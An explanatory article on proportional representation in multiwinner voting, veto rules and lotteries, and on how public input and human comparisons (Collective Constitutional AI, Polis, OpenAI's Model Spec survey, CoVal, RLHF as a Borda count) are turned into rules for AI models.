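Sauer (2026) notes in *Zwischen Substantiierung und Delegitimierung* that the court carefully rebutted BSW's arguments even though it had found the complaint inadmissible. He sees problems with this increasingly common approach but thinks it could serve a specific purpose in election disputes, where a party may publicly allege fraud, as BSW did.

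## What can a small group be guaranteed when several options are chosen or ruled out?

When a group picks several options, such as projects for a city budget, the voting rule can guarantee a minority the right to include an option or to keep one out, whatever everyone else does. This is possible because the group, unlike a parliament, doesn't have to form a majority afterwards.

### The right to include

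Suppose ten voters choose five projects out of ten. Six of them approve P1 to P5, and the other four approve Q1 to Q5. If the five projects with the most approvals win, P1 to P5 are chosen with six approvals each. The other four voters are 40% of the electorate and agree completely, but none of their projects is chosen.

Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed a minimum standard, called justified representation, in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014). If *n* voters choose *k* options, every group of at least *n*/*k* voters who all approve some option in common must include at least one voter who approves a winner. Here *n*/*k* is 2, so electing P1 to P5 fails the test.

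Swapping one P project for a Q project would be enough to pass, even though there are four voters, twice the required number. Two better-known rules give these voters more.

Proportional approval voting scores every possible set of winners. Each voter gives a set 1 point for the first member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the set with the most points wins.

| Winners | Points from the 6 | Points from the 4 | Total |
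|---|---|---|---|
| 5 P, 0 Q | 13.7 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 4 P, 1 Q | 12.5 | 4 | 16.5 |
| 3 P, 2 Q | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| 2 P, 3 Q | 9 | 7.3 | 16.3 |

A fourth P project would add 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 points, while a second Q project would add 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the rule selects three P projects and two Q projects.

The method of equal shares achieves this by giving each voter an equal budget. Each project costs 1 and there are five places to fill, so each of the ten voters receives 0.5. A project's supporters split its cost, and the rule buys whichever project costs each supporter least. P1 costs its six supporters 1/6 each, against 1/4 each for a Q project, so the rule buys P1, then P2 and P3. The six voters have now spent everything. The other four still have 2 between them, which buys Q1 and Q2.

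Equal shares doesn't always fill every place. If seven voters had backed the P projects and three the Q projects, the two sides would have had 3.5 and 1.5 to spend. They would have bought three P projects and one Q project, and a second rule would have been needed to fill the last place. Proportional approval voting always fills every place, but finding the best set can take impractically long in large elections. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, prove that a faster version keeps a strong form of the guarantee. It starts from any set of winners and swaps options one at a time until no swap raises the score by at least 1/*k*².

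### Equal satisfaction or equal power?

The two rules can imply different fair shares. Suppose four voters choose 12 of 14 options. Ann and Bob approve the same four options, and each also approves one that nobody else does. Carla and Dev each approve four options that nobody else approves.

Proportional approval voting elects the four options Ann and Bob share and all eight of Carla's and Dev's, so every voter gets four winners they approve. Equal shares gives each voter a budget of 3. Ann and Bob each spend 2 on the shared options and 1 on a personal option, so they each get five approved winners, while Carla and Dev can afford only three each.

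In their survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), Martin Lackner and Piotr Skowron explain that proportional approval voting aims at proportional welfare, while equal shares aims at proportional power, which lets a share of the voters decide the same share of the places. Ann and Bob can complain that proportional approval voting gives half the voters a third of the places, and Carla and Dev that equal shares penalises them for having unusual tastes.

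No rule that considers only how many winners each voter approves can fully reconcile these aims. Dominik Peters and Skowron proved in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2019) that such a rule cannot always divide places by power, even in a class of elections with a simple structure. Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, avoids this limit by letting proportional approval voting choose sets of different sizes, with a penalty for larger ones.

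### Stronger guarantees and smaller quotas

Justified representation guarantees a large group no more than a small one. Stronger versions apply to groups of at least ℓ × *n*/*k* voters who all approve the same ℓ options. Proportional justified representation requires that at least ℓ winners each be approved by some member of the group. Extended justified representation requires that at least one member approve at least ℓ winners. In the first example, either condition guarantees the four Q voters two projects.

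Members of real groups seldom approve exactly the same options. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, argue for versions in which the members need only one losing option in common. The method of equal shares, which some real participatory budgeting votes use, meets the stronger of these, EJR+. Core stability is more demanding still. It requires that no group of ℓ × *n*/*k* voters can find ℓ options such that every member approves more of them than of the winners. Nobody knows whether every election has a set of winners that meets this condition.

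Casey and Elkind extend protection to smaller groups by replacing *n*/*k* with the Droop quota, under which a group needs just over *n*/(*k* + 1) voters. They find a rule that satisfies each of the standard guarantees at this size. No general guarantee can go lower, because if the voters divide into *k* + 1 equal groups with nothing in common, *k* places can't cover them all.

Many elections allow a stronger guarantee than the general one, though. In *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting*, Becker and Frank (2025) look for the smallest quota that each election permits. In their example, a company has four offices and wants a committee of three. Each office has five staff: a manager, a salesperson, an engineer and two working students. All five approve a representative for their office. The manager, salesperson and engineer also each approve a company-wide representative for their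 role, but the students don't.

The usual rules elect three office representatives, which leaves the five people in the fourth office with nobody. This breaks no guarantee, because five people fall short of both quotas. Becker and Frank would elect the three role representatives instead. That leaves eight people unrepresented, but the largest group of them with a shared candidate is the two students in one office. The smaller quota prevents any large like-minded group from missing out, but fewer people are represented overall.

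A guarantee may also make little difference to who wins. Earlier studies of simulated elections found that most committees already satisfied extended justified representation. Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, found much more variation using votes from real participatory budgeting elections. Justified representation and EJR+ often ruled out few committees, but in some elections they ruled out a great many, and adding or removing one place could sharply change the share ruled out. In a 2022 vote in Warsaw's Praga-Północ district, only a small fraction of committees satisfied EJR+ at certain sizes. Whoever sets the number of places therefore partly determines how much protection a minority gets.

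### The right to exclude

A minority with a guaranteed place can still end up with other winners that it finds intolerable. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed voting by veto, which he designed to protect individuals from unfair treatment. Hervé Moulin extended the idea to groups in 1981 with the proportional veto, which lets a share of the voters exclude about the same share of the options. With *m* options and *n* voters, a group of *s* can exclude

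$$\left\lceil \frac{ms}{n}\right\rceil-1$$

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. The group gets slightly less than its full share because otherwise two halves of the electorate could between them exclude everything.

The hiring committee, with its 14 members and five candidates, shows how this works.

| Group | Ranking | Vetoes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | *a d e c b* | 2 | *b*, *c* |
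| 5 | *b c d e a* | 1 | *a* |
| 3 | *c e d b a* | 1 | *a* |

Groups can also combine their vetoes, but here that excludes nobody else. The remaining candidates, *d* and *e*, form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that this core always contains at least one option. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020), he also showed that it is the smallest core that any rule of this kind can guarantee to be non-empty.

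The veto removes *a*, the plurality winner, but a minority can also use it to remove the Condorcet winner, as the group of 6 does with *c*. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) places the proportional veto core and the Borda count among the rules that give majorities the least power, because an option can lose under either rule even if more than half the voters rank it first.

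Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, describes one way to measure the downside. Suppose voters and options are points in space, and each voter wants a winner as close as possible. A rule's distortion is the worst possible ratio between the voters' total distance to its winner and their total distance to the best option. No rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 without using randomness, and some rules achieve 3. With *m* options, the proportional veto core's ratio can be as high as 2*m* − 1, which is 9 for five options. These worst cases don't show how much worse the winner usually is. In *k-Approval Veto* (2025), Fatih Erdem Kızılkaya and David Kempe propose a range of compromises that make an option harder to veto if more voters rank it among their top *k*. Setting *k* to 1 favours majorities, and setting it to *m* produces Moulin's proportional veto core.

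Another weakness of the veto is that its size depends on how many options there are. Suppose the group of 6 nominates five duplicates of *a*, making ten candidates. The other eight members all rank the six versions of *a* last, but together they can exclude only five, so one survives. A minority's veto therefore gives it little protection if its opponents can add options freely.

### Adding individual consent

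Because the proportional veto uses only rankings, it can choose an option that no voter finds acceptable. Suppose three voters consider four options, A, B, C and D. Each voter ranks a different one of A, B and C last, ranks D third, and finds only their top two acceptable. Each voter can exclude one option, so together they exclude A, B and C. D wins, even though two of the three voters accept each of the other options.

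*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to decide which options have collective consent. Each voter gives both a ranking and a list of acceptable options, and the group may accept all of the options, some or none. Something else then determines which of the accepted options the group uses.

The disapproval veto core lets a group of *s* out of *n* voters block an option if they all find it unacceptable and agree that more than a fraction 1 − *s*/*n* of the options are better. So a group of 30% can block an option its members all find unacceptable if they agree that more than 70% of the options are better. This gives minorities proportional power, but on its own it can accept very unpopular options. It would accept D in the example, because no two voters agree on enough better options.

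The approval-weighted veto core compares the size of the blocking group with the number of voters who accept the option, instead of with the whole electorate. If *t* voters accept an option, a group of *s* voters can block it when they prefer more than a fraction 1 − *s*/*t* of the options to it. An option that fewer voters accept is therefore easier to block, and one that nobody accepts fails automatically.

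The hardest case for a minority is when everybody else accepts the option. Then *t* is *n* − *s*, so the minority can always exclude a share of the options equal to

$$\frac{s}{n-s}$$

| Size of the group | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Small groups get little more than their proportional share, while groups close to half the voters get much more. An option that most voters reject can never pass. Its opponents outnumber its supporters, so *s*/*t* is greater than 1 and the required share of better options is negative.

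Dong and colleagues tested these rules on 319 sets of four AI responses to ethical prompts. The sets came from a public dataset in which people ranked the responses and could flag any they found unacceptable. The researchers also tested a majority threshold, which accepts every response that at least half the raters find acceptable. The table shows how many sets had at least one response with the problem described that each rule accepted.

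| Rule | A minority could block it under proportional veto | Under half the raters accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 50 | 0 |
| Disapproval veto core | 0 | 52 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definitions, but the other two rules failed in about one set in six. When at least half the raters accept a response, a group can block it only if it contains more than a quarter of the raters and they all prefer the other three responses, so the majority threshold's 50 failures weren't caused by a few eccentric raters.

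Some of these rates are probably too high and others too low. Dong and colleagues left out prompts for which nobody flagged a response. Neither problem could have arisen on those prompts, so the failure rates across all prompts would be lower. But flagging was optional, and they counted every unflagged response as acceptable, though some raters may not have bothered to flag a response they disliked.

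The approval-weighted core can also accept a mediocre option when a much better one is available. In 175 of the 319 sets, there was at least one response that every rater accepted, yet in 132 of those the rule also let through a response that somebody had rejected. Dong and colleagues fix this by adding a step that compares the surviving options in pairs and keeps only those that beat or tie every other, directly or through a chain of such results. With this step, if any response has unanimous acceptance, only unanimously accepted responses pass.

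Moulin showed that *s*/*n* is the most veto power a rule can give every group without sometimes excluding every option. *s*/(*n* − *s*) exceeds that limit, and in the example with A, B, C and D, the approval-weighted core excludes all of them. That result is sensible if the group can draft new options, but not if it has to choose one today.

The study also assumes that voters answer truthfully. Voters can't help block an option they have accepted, so anyone who knows the rule has a reason to call an option unacceptable when they merely like it less than another. The raters in this dataset had little to gain from this, but people voting on a binding decision might have more to gain.

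### When there is only one winner

None of these rules can give a minority its share of a single indivisible decision. If 60 voters want X and 40 want Y, one side gets everything. Casey and Elkind point out that when only one option is chosen (*k* = 1), ordinary justified representation applies only if all the voters approve the same option, and the Droop version protects only majorities. The proportional veto gives the 40 voters no vetoes, because 40% of two options rounds up to one, and the rule then subtracts one.

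A group that makes many decisions can share them out among its voters over time. Dominik Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a rule that records how many past decisions each voter has approved of and favours those who have approved of the fewest. If 30% of the voters agree on at least one option in every round, they will approve of the decision in at least 30% of rounds.

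Peters applies proportionality to the human ratings that developers use to train language models. Suppose 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If the majority decides each prompt separately, it will reject emojis every time. Under a proportional rule, emojis would be favored for about 40% of prompts. But this rule gives every decision equal weight, so a minority could get its way on 40% of them and still lose all the ones it cares about most.

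For a one-off decision, the alternative is a lottery. Under random dictatorship, one randomly drawn ballot decides, so an option that 40% of voters put first has a 40% chance of winning.

It can ignore obvious compromises, though. *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) gives an example with five voters and ten projects.

| Voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
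| 2 | *p*₃ | *p*₂ | *p*₁ |
| 1 | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₁ |
| 2 | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₁₀ |

All five voters rank project *p*₂ first or second, but it has only a 20% chance of winning. Project *p*₁ has a 40% chance, although three of the voters rank it last.

Critics also object to leaving so much to luck. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that random dictatorship randomises in almost every election, and that cautious voters may prefer a certain result if the group won't repeat the decision often. It favours maximal lotteries, which always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and use chance only when there isn't. But maximal lotteries aren't proportional, since a minority facing a solid majority has no chance of winning. Voters may also distrust the draw. *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (2025) reports that, in its author's experience,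 most people strongly dislike random dictatorship, partly because they can't check that the draw was fair. This is one person's impression, but officials could indeed discard a result they disliked and draw again.

### Lotteries that reward compromise

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, try to keep the minority's share of power without losing the compromise. In one of their two methods, the Nash lottery, each voter *i* gives each option *x* a rating *r*, and the rule chooses the winning probabilities *p* that maximise

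$$\sum_i \log\Bigl(\sum_x r_{ix}\,p_x\Bigr)$$

The inner sum is the rating that voter *i* can expect from the lottery. Because of the logarithm, a lottery scores very badly if it leaves any voter with almost nothing. If 60 voters rate X at 1 and Y at 0, and 40 do the reverse, the best lottery gives X a 60% chance and Y a 40% chance.

Now suppose voters can also choose a compromise, Z. Z wins for certain if the 60 rate it at 0.6 or more and the 40 rate it at 0.4 or more, meaning that each side likes it at least as much as the lottery it would otherwise face. Under majority rule, the 60 would have no reason to accept Z, because they could elect X.

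Their other method, MaxParC, uses conditional promises. A rating of 13 for an option means "I will approve this if fewer than 13% of voters don't." The rule determines which options each voter approves, then draws one ballot at random. Of the options approved on that ballot, the one with the most approvals overall wins. A voter can therefore support a compromise without risking their share of the lottery if too many others refuse to support it.

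Heitzig and Simmons compared these methods with others in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. They measured each voter's satisfaction on a scale from 0% for their least preferred option to 100% for their favourite.

| Methods | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, score voting, instant runoff | 67% |
| Nash lottery, MaxParC and a Condorcet method | 61% |
| Random dictatorship | 57% |

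Chance still played a large part. The likeliest winner had an average probability of about 65% under MaxParC and 53% under the Nash lottery.

### Proportional power or majority rule?

Supporters of majority rule can cite these results. The majoritarian methods mostly satisfied the simulated voters more than the proportional methods did, and most of those voters usually preferred the majoritarian results. Majority rule also treats every vote alike and lets as many people as possible have their way in any choice between two options. If a lottery gives 40% of voters their way four times in ten, then in those four cases the other 60% have to accept a result that most people oppose.

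Heitzig and Simmons reply that equal votes don't give people equal power, since a faction with 49% of the votes or seats may be unable to influence any decision. They also argue that the loss of satisfaction from switching to MaxParC is small compared with the inequality majority rule produces. In more than three quarters of their simulated cases, the gap in satisfaction between the average and worst-off voters under score voting was at least seven times the average loss from the switch.

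The strength of this reply depends on whether the same people keep losing. If majorities shift from one issue to the next, most voters win some of the time, and a proportional rule reduces satisfaction without adding much fairness. If one group is always outvoted, the case for proportional power is much stronger. But in that case the voters are also likely to face many decisions, so they can often take turns instead of using the lottery.

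Lotteries are least attractive for a single high-stakes decision, and Heitzig and Simmons think they suit everyday choices better. A 40% chance of winning gives little protection to a minority that could lose something essential. A veto protects that minority more reliably if there are enough options. A group with 40% of voters can't exclude either of two options, but it can exclude one of three or three of eight.

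## How has public input on AI behaviour been turned into rules?

Companies that build AI systems write rules for how those systems should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public what their models should do, and researchers have tried other ways of turning many opinions into a short text. In most of these exercises, as in a vote, somebody proposes options, participants fill in some kind of ballot, and a procedure combines the ballots. That procedure determines whether a small group can add or block a rule.

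### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in AI, asked Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a panel of 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

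Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass on each one, so the ballot resembled an approval ballot. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, including seven based on Anthropic's existing constitution.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. This gave them a lot of control over the options. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't do that. That reason applies less to today's AI agents, which can send messages and use other software.

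### Group-aware consensus

The researchers didn't simply choose the statements with the most support. Polis places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map, then uses a clustering algorithm to divide them into opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis then scores each statement:

$$\text{score}=\prod_g \frac{A_g+1}{V_g+2}$$

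Here *A* is the number of people in group *g* who agreed with the statement, and *V* is the number in the group who voted on it. Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees, and the score is the product of these estimates. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and make little difference once many people have voted. Huang and colleagues used this product, which they call group-aware consensus, to choose statements for the constitution.

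Suppose one group has 800 members, another has 100, and everybody votes on three statements.

| Statement | Agreement among the 800 | Agreement among the 100 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 82% | 0.19 |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Z | 20% | 100% | 29% | 0.20 |

Y scores much higher than X, although X has more support overall. X also scores slightly lower than Z, which only 29% of participants support. The group of 100 nearly has a veto, because a statement that only 20% of its members agree with can't score above 0.21, whatever the other 800 think. But the group can't get its own statement, Z, adopted, because the larger group can block it in the same way.

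The Computational Democracy Project says it intends the score to let even one small, united group keep a statement from scoring highly, as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority".

In Anthropic's exercise, Polis found two groups, of 708 and 386 people, which add up to slightly more than the reported panel. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. Neither group's agreement rate can exceed 1, so a statement needed agreement from about 72% of each group to qualify. If everybody had voted, 107 members of the smaller group, about 10% of all participants, could have kept out a statement that everyone else supported. In the larger group, it would have taken 195 members, or 18% of all participants.

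In practice, far fewer people could have done it, because nobody voted on everything. The 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average. If both groups voted at the same rate, about 49 of those came from the smaller group, and 13 people who declined to agree would have been enough.

### The choice of groups

A minority has this power only if Polis identifies it as a group. If Polis had put all 900 people in the example into one group, X would have scored 0.82 and Y 0.70. In principle, a coordinated bloc could gain a veto by voting alike, and differently from everyone else, until Polis treated it as a separate group.

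Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticise Polis for relying on a single division of the participants. They also show that multiplying the groups' support rates can put a statement ahead even though most of the larger group doesn't support it. Suppose groups of 70 and 30 people vote on two statements, each with 60 supporters. If 60% of each group supports the first, it scores 0.36. If the second has 30 supporters in each group, its rates are 43% and 100%, so it scores 0.43 and wins.

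Remesh, another deliberation platform, scores a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group instead of multiplying the groups' rates. The first statement then scores 0.60 and the second 0.43, which reverses their order. However, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that the two measures track each other closely in real Polis data with two opinion groups. The choice of groups may therefore matter more than how the score combines their agreement rates.

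Blair and colleagues propose testing a statement across many divisions of the participants. For each of the other statements, they separate those who approve it from those who don't, measure how well the first statement does on both sides, and average the results. In their experiments, this method was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's single grouping.

### From the statements to a trained model

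Several people had submitted the same ideas in different words. If these statements had not been merged, popular ideas would have taken up several principles and gained extra weight in training, much as clones multiply support under the Borda count. Three researchers independently merged similar statements, settled their differences by consensus, and reworded the results as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final constitution had 75 principles, according to Anthropic's comparison (2023).

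The researchers used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges answers against written principles and learns from those judgements. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the public's and Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it shouldn't.

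The models performed about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test of social stereotypes. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness but scored Anthropic's version 22 Elo points higher for harmlessness, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an Anthropic policy memo, describes the models as equally helpful and harmless, which is fair given the small gap.

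The public model's answers were also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the spectrum from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles about impartiality. So a model trained on the public's rules can be less representative of the public's views, and the public may have wanted this.

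These tests didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. The constitution also gave all principles equal weight and left the model to resolve any conflicts between them.

### Was this majority rule?

The process required more than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. With groups of 708 and 386, a statement needed support from at least about 82% of participants overall to reach a score of 0.723, assuming both groups voted at the same rate. If the two groups supported it equally, it needed 85%. Neither a simple majority nor a minority could therefore have added a principle.

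In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) object that the process offers no formal guarantees and doesn't use established results from social choice theory. They suggest treating the choice of a constitution as an election with multiple winners, where the candidates are values. Theorists could then use existing conditions, such as justified representation, to evaluate and design the process.

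The cut-off arguably gave both opinion groups substantial protection. At least 72% of the smaller group's voters agreed with each selected statement, so that group got far more principles it liked than its 35% share of the participants would justify. But the cut-off protected only the two groups that Polis found, whereas justified representation would also protect a large enough like-minded minority spread across both.

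The usual guarantees also depend on complete ballots, but here the average statement received votes from only about one in seven participants. Huang and colleagues published the votes, so researchers can test other selection rules on the same data. But even a rule with strong guarantees would not reduce the moderators' power, because it could choose only among the statements they kept.

### OpenAI's Model Spec survey

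OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four replies that language models had written to reflect different views, and explained their choices. They didn't vote on the Model Spec or read all of it.

OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

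The 80% average doesn't show whether a minority consistently lost out. It could mean that everybody disagreed with a fifth of the rankings, or that a fifth of the participants disagreed with all of them. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, and left disagreements among them for future research. The figure also depends on how one language model interpreted the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might rank the replies differently.

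OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to its Model Spec. In the first, a language model looked for patterns, suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. This resembles majority rule, since a change that pleases more people than it displeases will usually raise average agreement. In the second, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

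Neither method decided which changes were made. OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against the company's safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less willing to change rules higher up the Model Spec's hierarchy, which take priority over those below them.

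OpenAI argues that people who judge individual replies may overlook effects on society. Someone might reasonably approve of one persuasive political message without considering what happens when a company's systems can produce millions. Participants might likewise approve of erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. This is a good reason not to adopt survey results automatically, but OpenAI could have raised these concerns with the participants and asked them again. It also didn't check the final proposals with them.

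### CoVal

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset from the same survey that records why participants preferred some replies to others. After ranking the four replies to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

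The full version keeps criteria that conflict. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion tells the model to avoid religious commentary and another tells it to include relevant Islamic context. To score a reply, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of the criteria it meets, then divide by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes

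$$\bar r\times n^{1/4}$$

where *r̄* is its average rating and *n* is the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 also contributes 10. Participants didn't see each other's criteria, so the author was always the only rater. One person with a strong opinion can therefore affect the score as much as 16 people with moderate ones.

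For each prompt, the core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict and gives them equal weight. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The two versions barely differed in a follow-up study with 982 people. Each was right just over 60% of the time when predicting which of two replies a person would prefer, and the two versions put pairs of replies in the same order about 90% of the time. But the replies were all versions of the one that the original participants had ranked highest, so the study provides little evidence about how much is lost by discarding minority criteria when replies differ sharply.

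Dong and colleagues used the CoVal dataset to test minority vetoes. OpenAI presents CoVal as a research tool and says its criteria reflect the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

### Language models that draft the options

Polis participants can vote only on statements that somebody has already written. A language model can instead draft options from people's opinions, including compromises that nobody has proposed.

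*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process for turning public input into policy. After an initial vote, participants' responses are ranked by their agreement rate in whichever population group agrees with them least, and GPT-4 turns the highest-ranked responses into policy clauses. A group's size does not affect the score, so whoever chooses which groups to count determines who has a veto.

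The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, drafts several statements for a group and chooses one. According to *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, it combines rankings of the drafts using the Schulze rule, and participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The Schulze rule is resistant to clones, which is useful when the drafts are similar, but it gives small groups no veto, because a draft that most members rank first always wins.

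Fish and colleagues developed a method that selects several statements and assigns each to an equal share of the participants. To choose five statements for 100 people, for example, a language model first searches for a statement that 20 of them would all rate highly. The method adds that statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats the process with the remaining 80.

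If the language model drafts statements and predicts ratings perfectly, then whenever 20 people would all give some possible statement at least a certain rating, at least one of them gets a statement they rate that highly. Twenty people who agree can therefore add a statement but can't block anybody else's, which is the opposite of a small group's power under Polis's score.

In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues collected opinions from 100 Americans and reduced them to five statements. They then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each. Of the new sample, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

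A list like this can include opposing positions, which is useful for describing public opinion but a problem when a single AI model has to follow every item. A rule that requires broad agreement avoids the contradictions, but may favour vague statements. Fish and colleagues designed their guarantee around complete viewpoints partly because they expected that spreading representation across statements about separate aspects of an issue would make those statements vague and inoffensive. A constitution that accepts only what 72% of each group supports is likely to have the same weakness.

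*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) applies proportional methods to AI constitutions. It starts with two existing datasets, one of people's reasons for preferring one AI reply to another and one of general statements about how AI should behave. For the general statements, it uses a clustering method that is meant to keep different value groups represented, with each cluster covering at least three statements. A language model then summarises the clusters as candidate principles.

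The last step may undo some of this protection because it favours typical views over unusual ones. It ranks the general principles by how close they are to the centre of all the candidates, a rough measure of consensus, and keeps the highest-ranked. In comparisons, people strongly preferred the result to a constitution inferred from preferences alone, but nobody voted on the individual principles.

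### The final decision

Neither company gave participants the final say. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public constitution, but its production model, Claude, used the company's own constitution, according to Anthropic's 2023 memo. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and representatives of different departments approve the final version, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Public feedback has led to many changes, but OpenAI decides which ones to make. A bloc of participants could be decisive in how a statement or reply scored without being able to change a product's rules.

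In the newest large exercise, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), participants chose among lists of hopes, fears and policies but were not asked for rules. In the survey, 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

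## Which voting rule does training an AI on human comparisons amount to?

A developer can also train an AI on people's choices between responses, without writing any rules. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) analyses as a way of combining conflicting judgements. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score. Finally, the developer trains the AI to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

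The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which also produces the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. If responses *a* and *b* have scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the formula predicts that a rater will prefer *a* with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. If all raters want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, this is an ordinary statistical estimate. But if they want different things, fitting the model amounts to holding a vote, because it still has only one score for each response and the data usually don't show who made which choice.

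### The Borda result

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that training an AI on human comparisons ranks responses by Borda count. They define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random rater prefers it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. This gives the same ranking as counting points. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

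Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A B C and the other 40% rank them B C A.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three of the raters' percentages. The best fit matches each response's average win rate, which is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C in both columns. B therefore gets the highest score, although 60% of raters rank A first.

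The last step of training can magnify a narrow lead. B's score is 0.31 higher than A's. If the original AI was equally likely to give either response, mild training makes B 1.4 times as likely as A, but training ten times as strong makes B 21 times as likely.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Raters compare only a small sample of possible responses, and the reward model estimates scores for the rest from features they share with that sample. The Borda count is therefore an idealised description of the method, and a real reward model may rank responses differently.

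### What this means for small groups

In the example, the 40% get their favourite because the majority finds it tolerable. Borda tends to favour responses that most people accept over responses that divide them, so a minority that strongly dislikes a response can pull down its score. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness.

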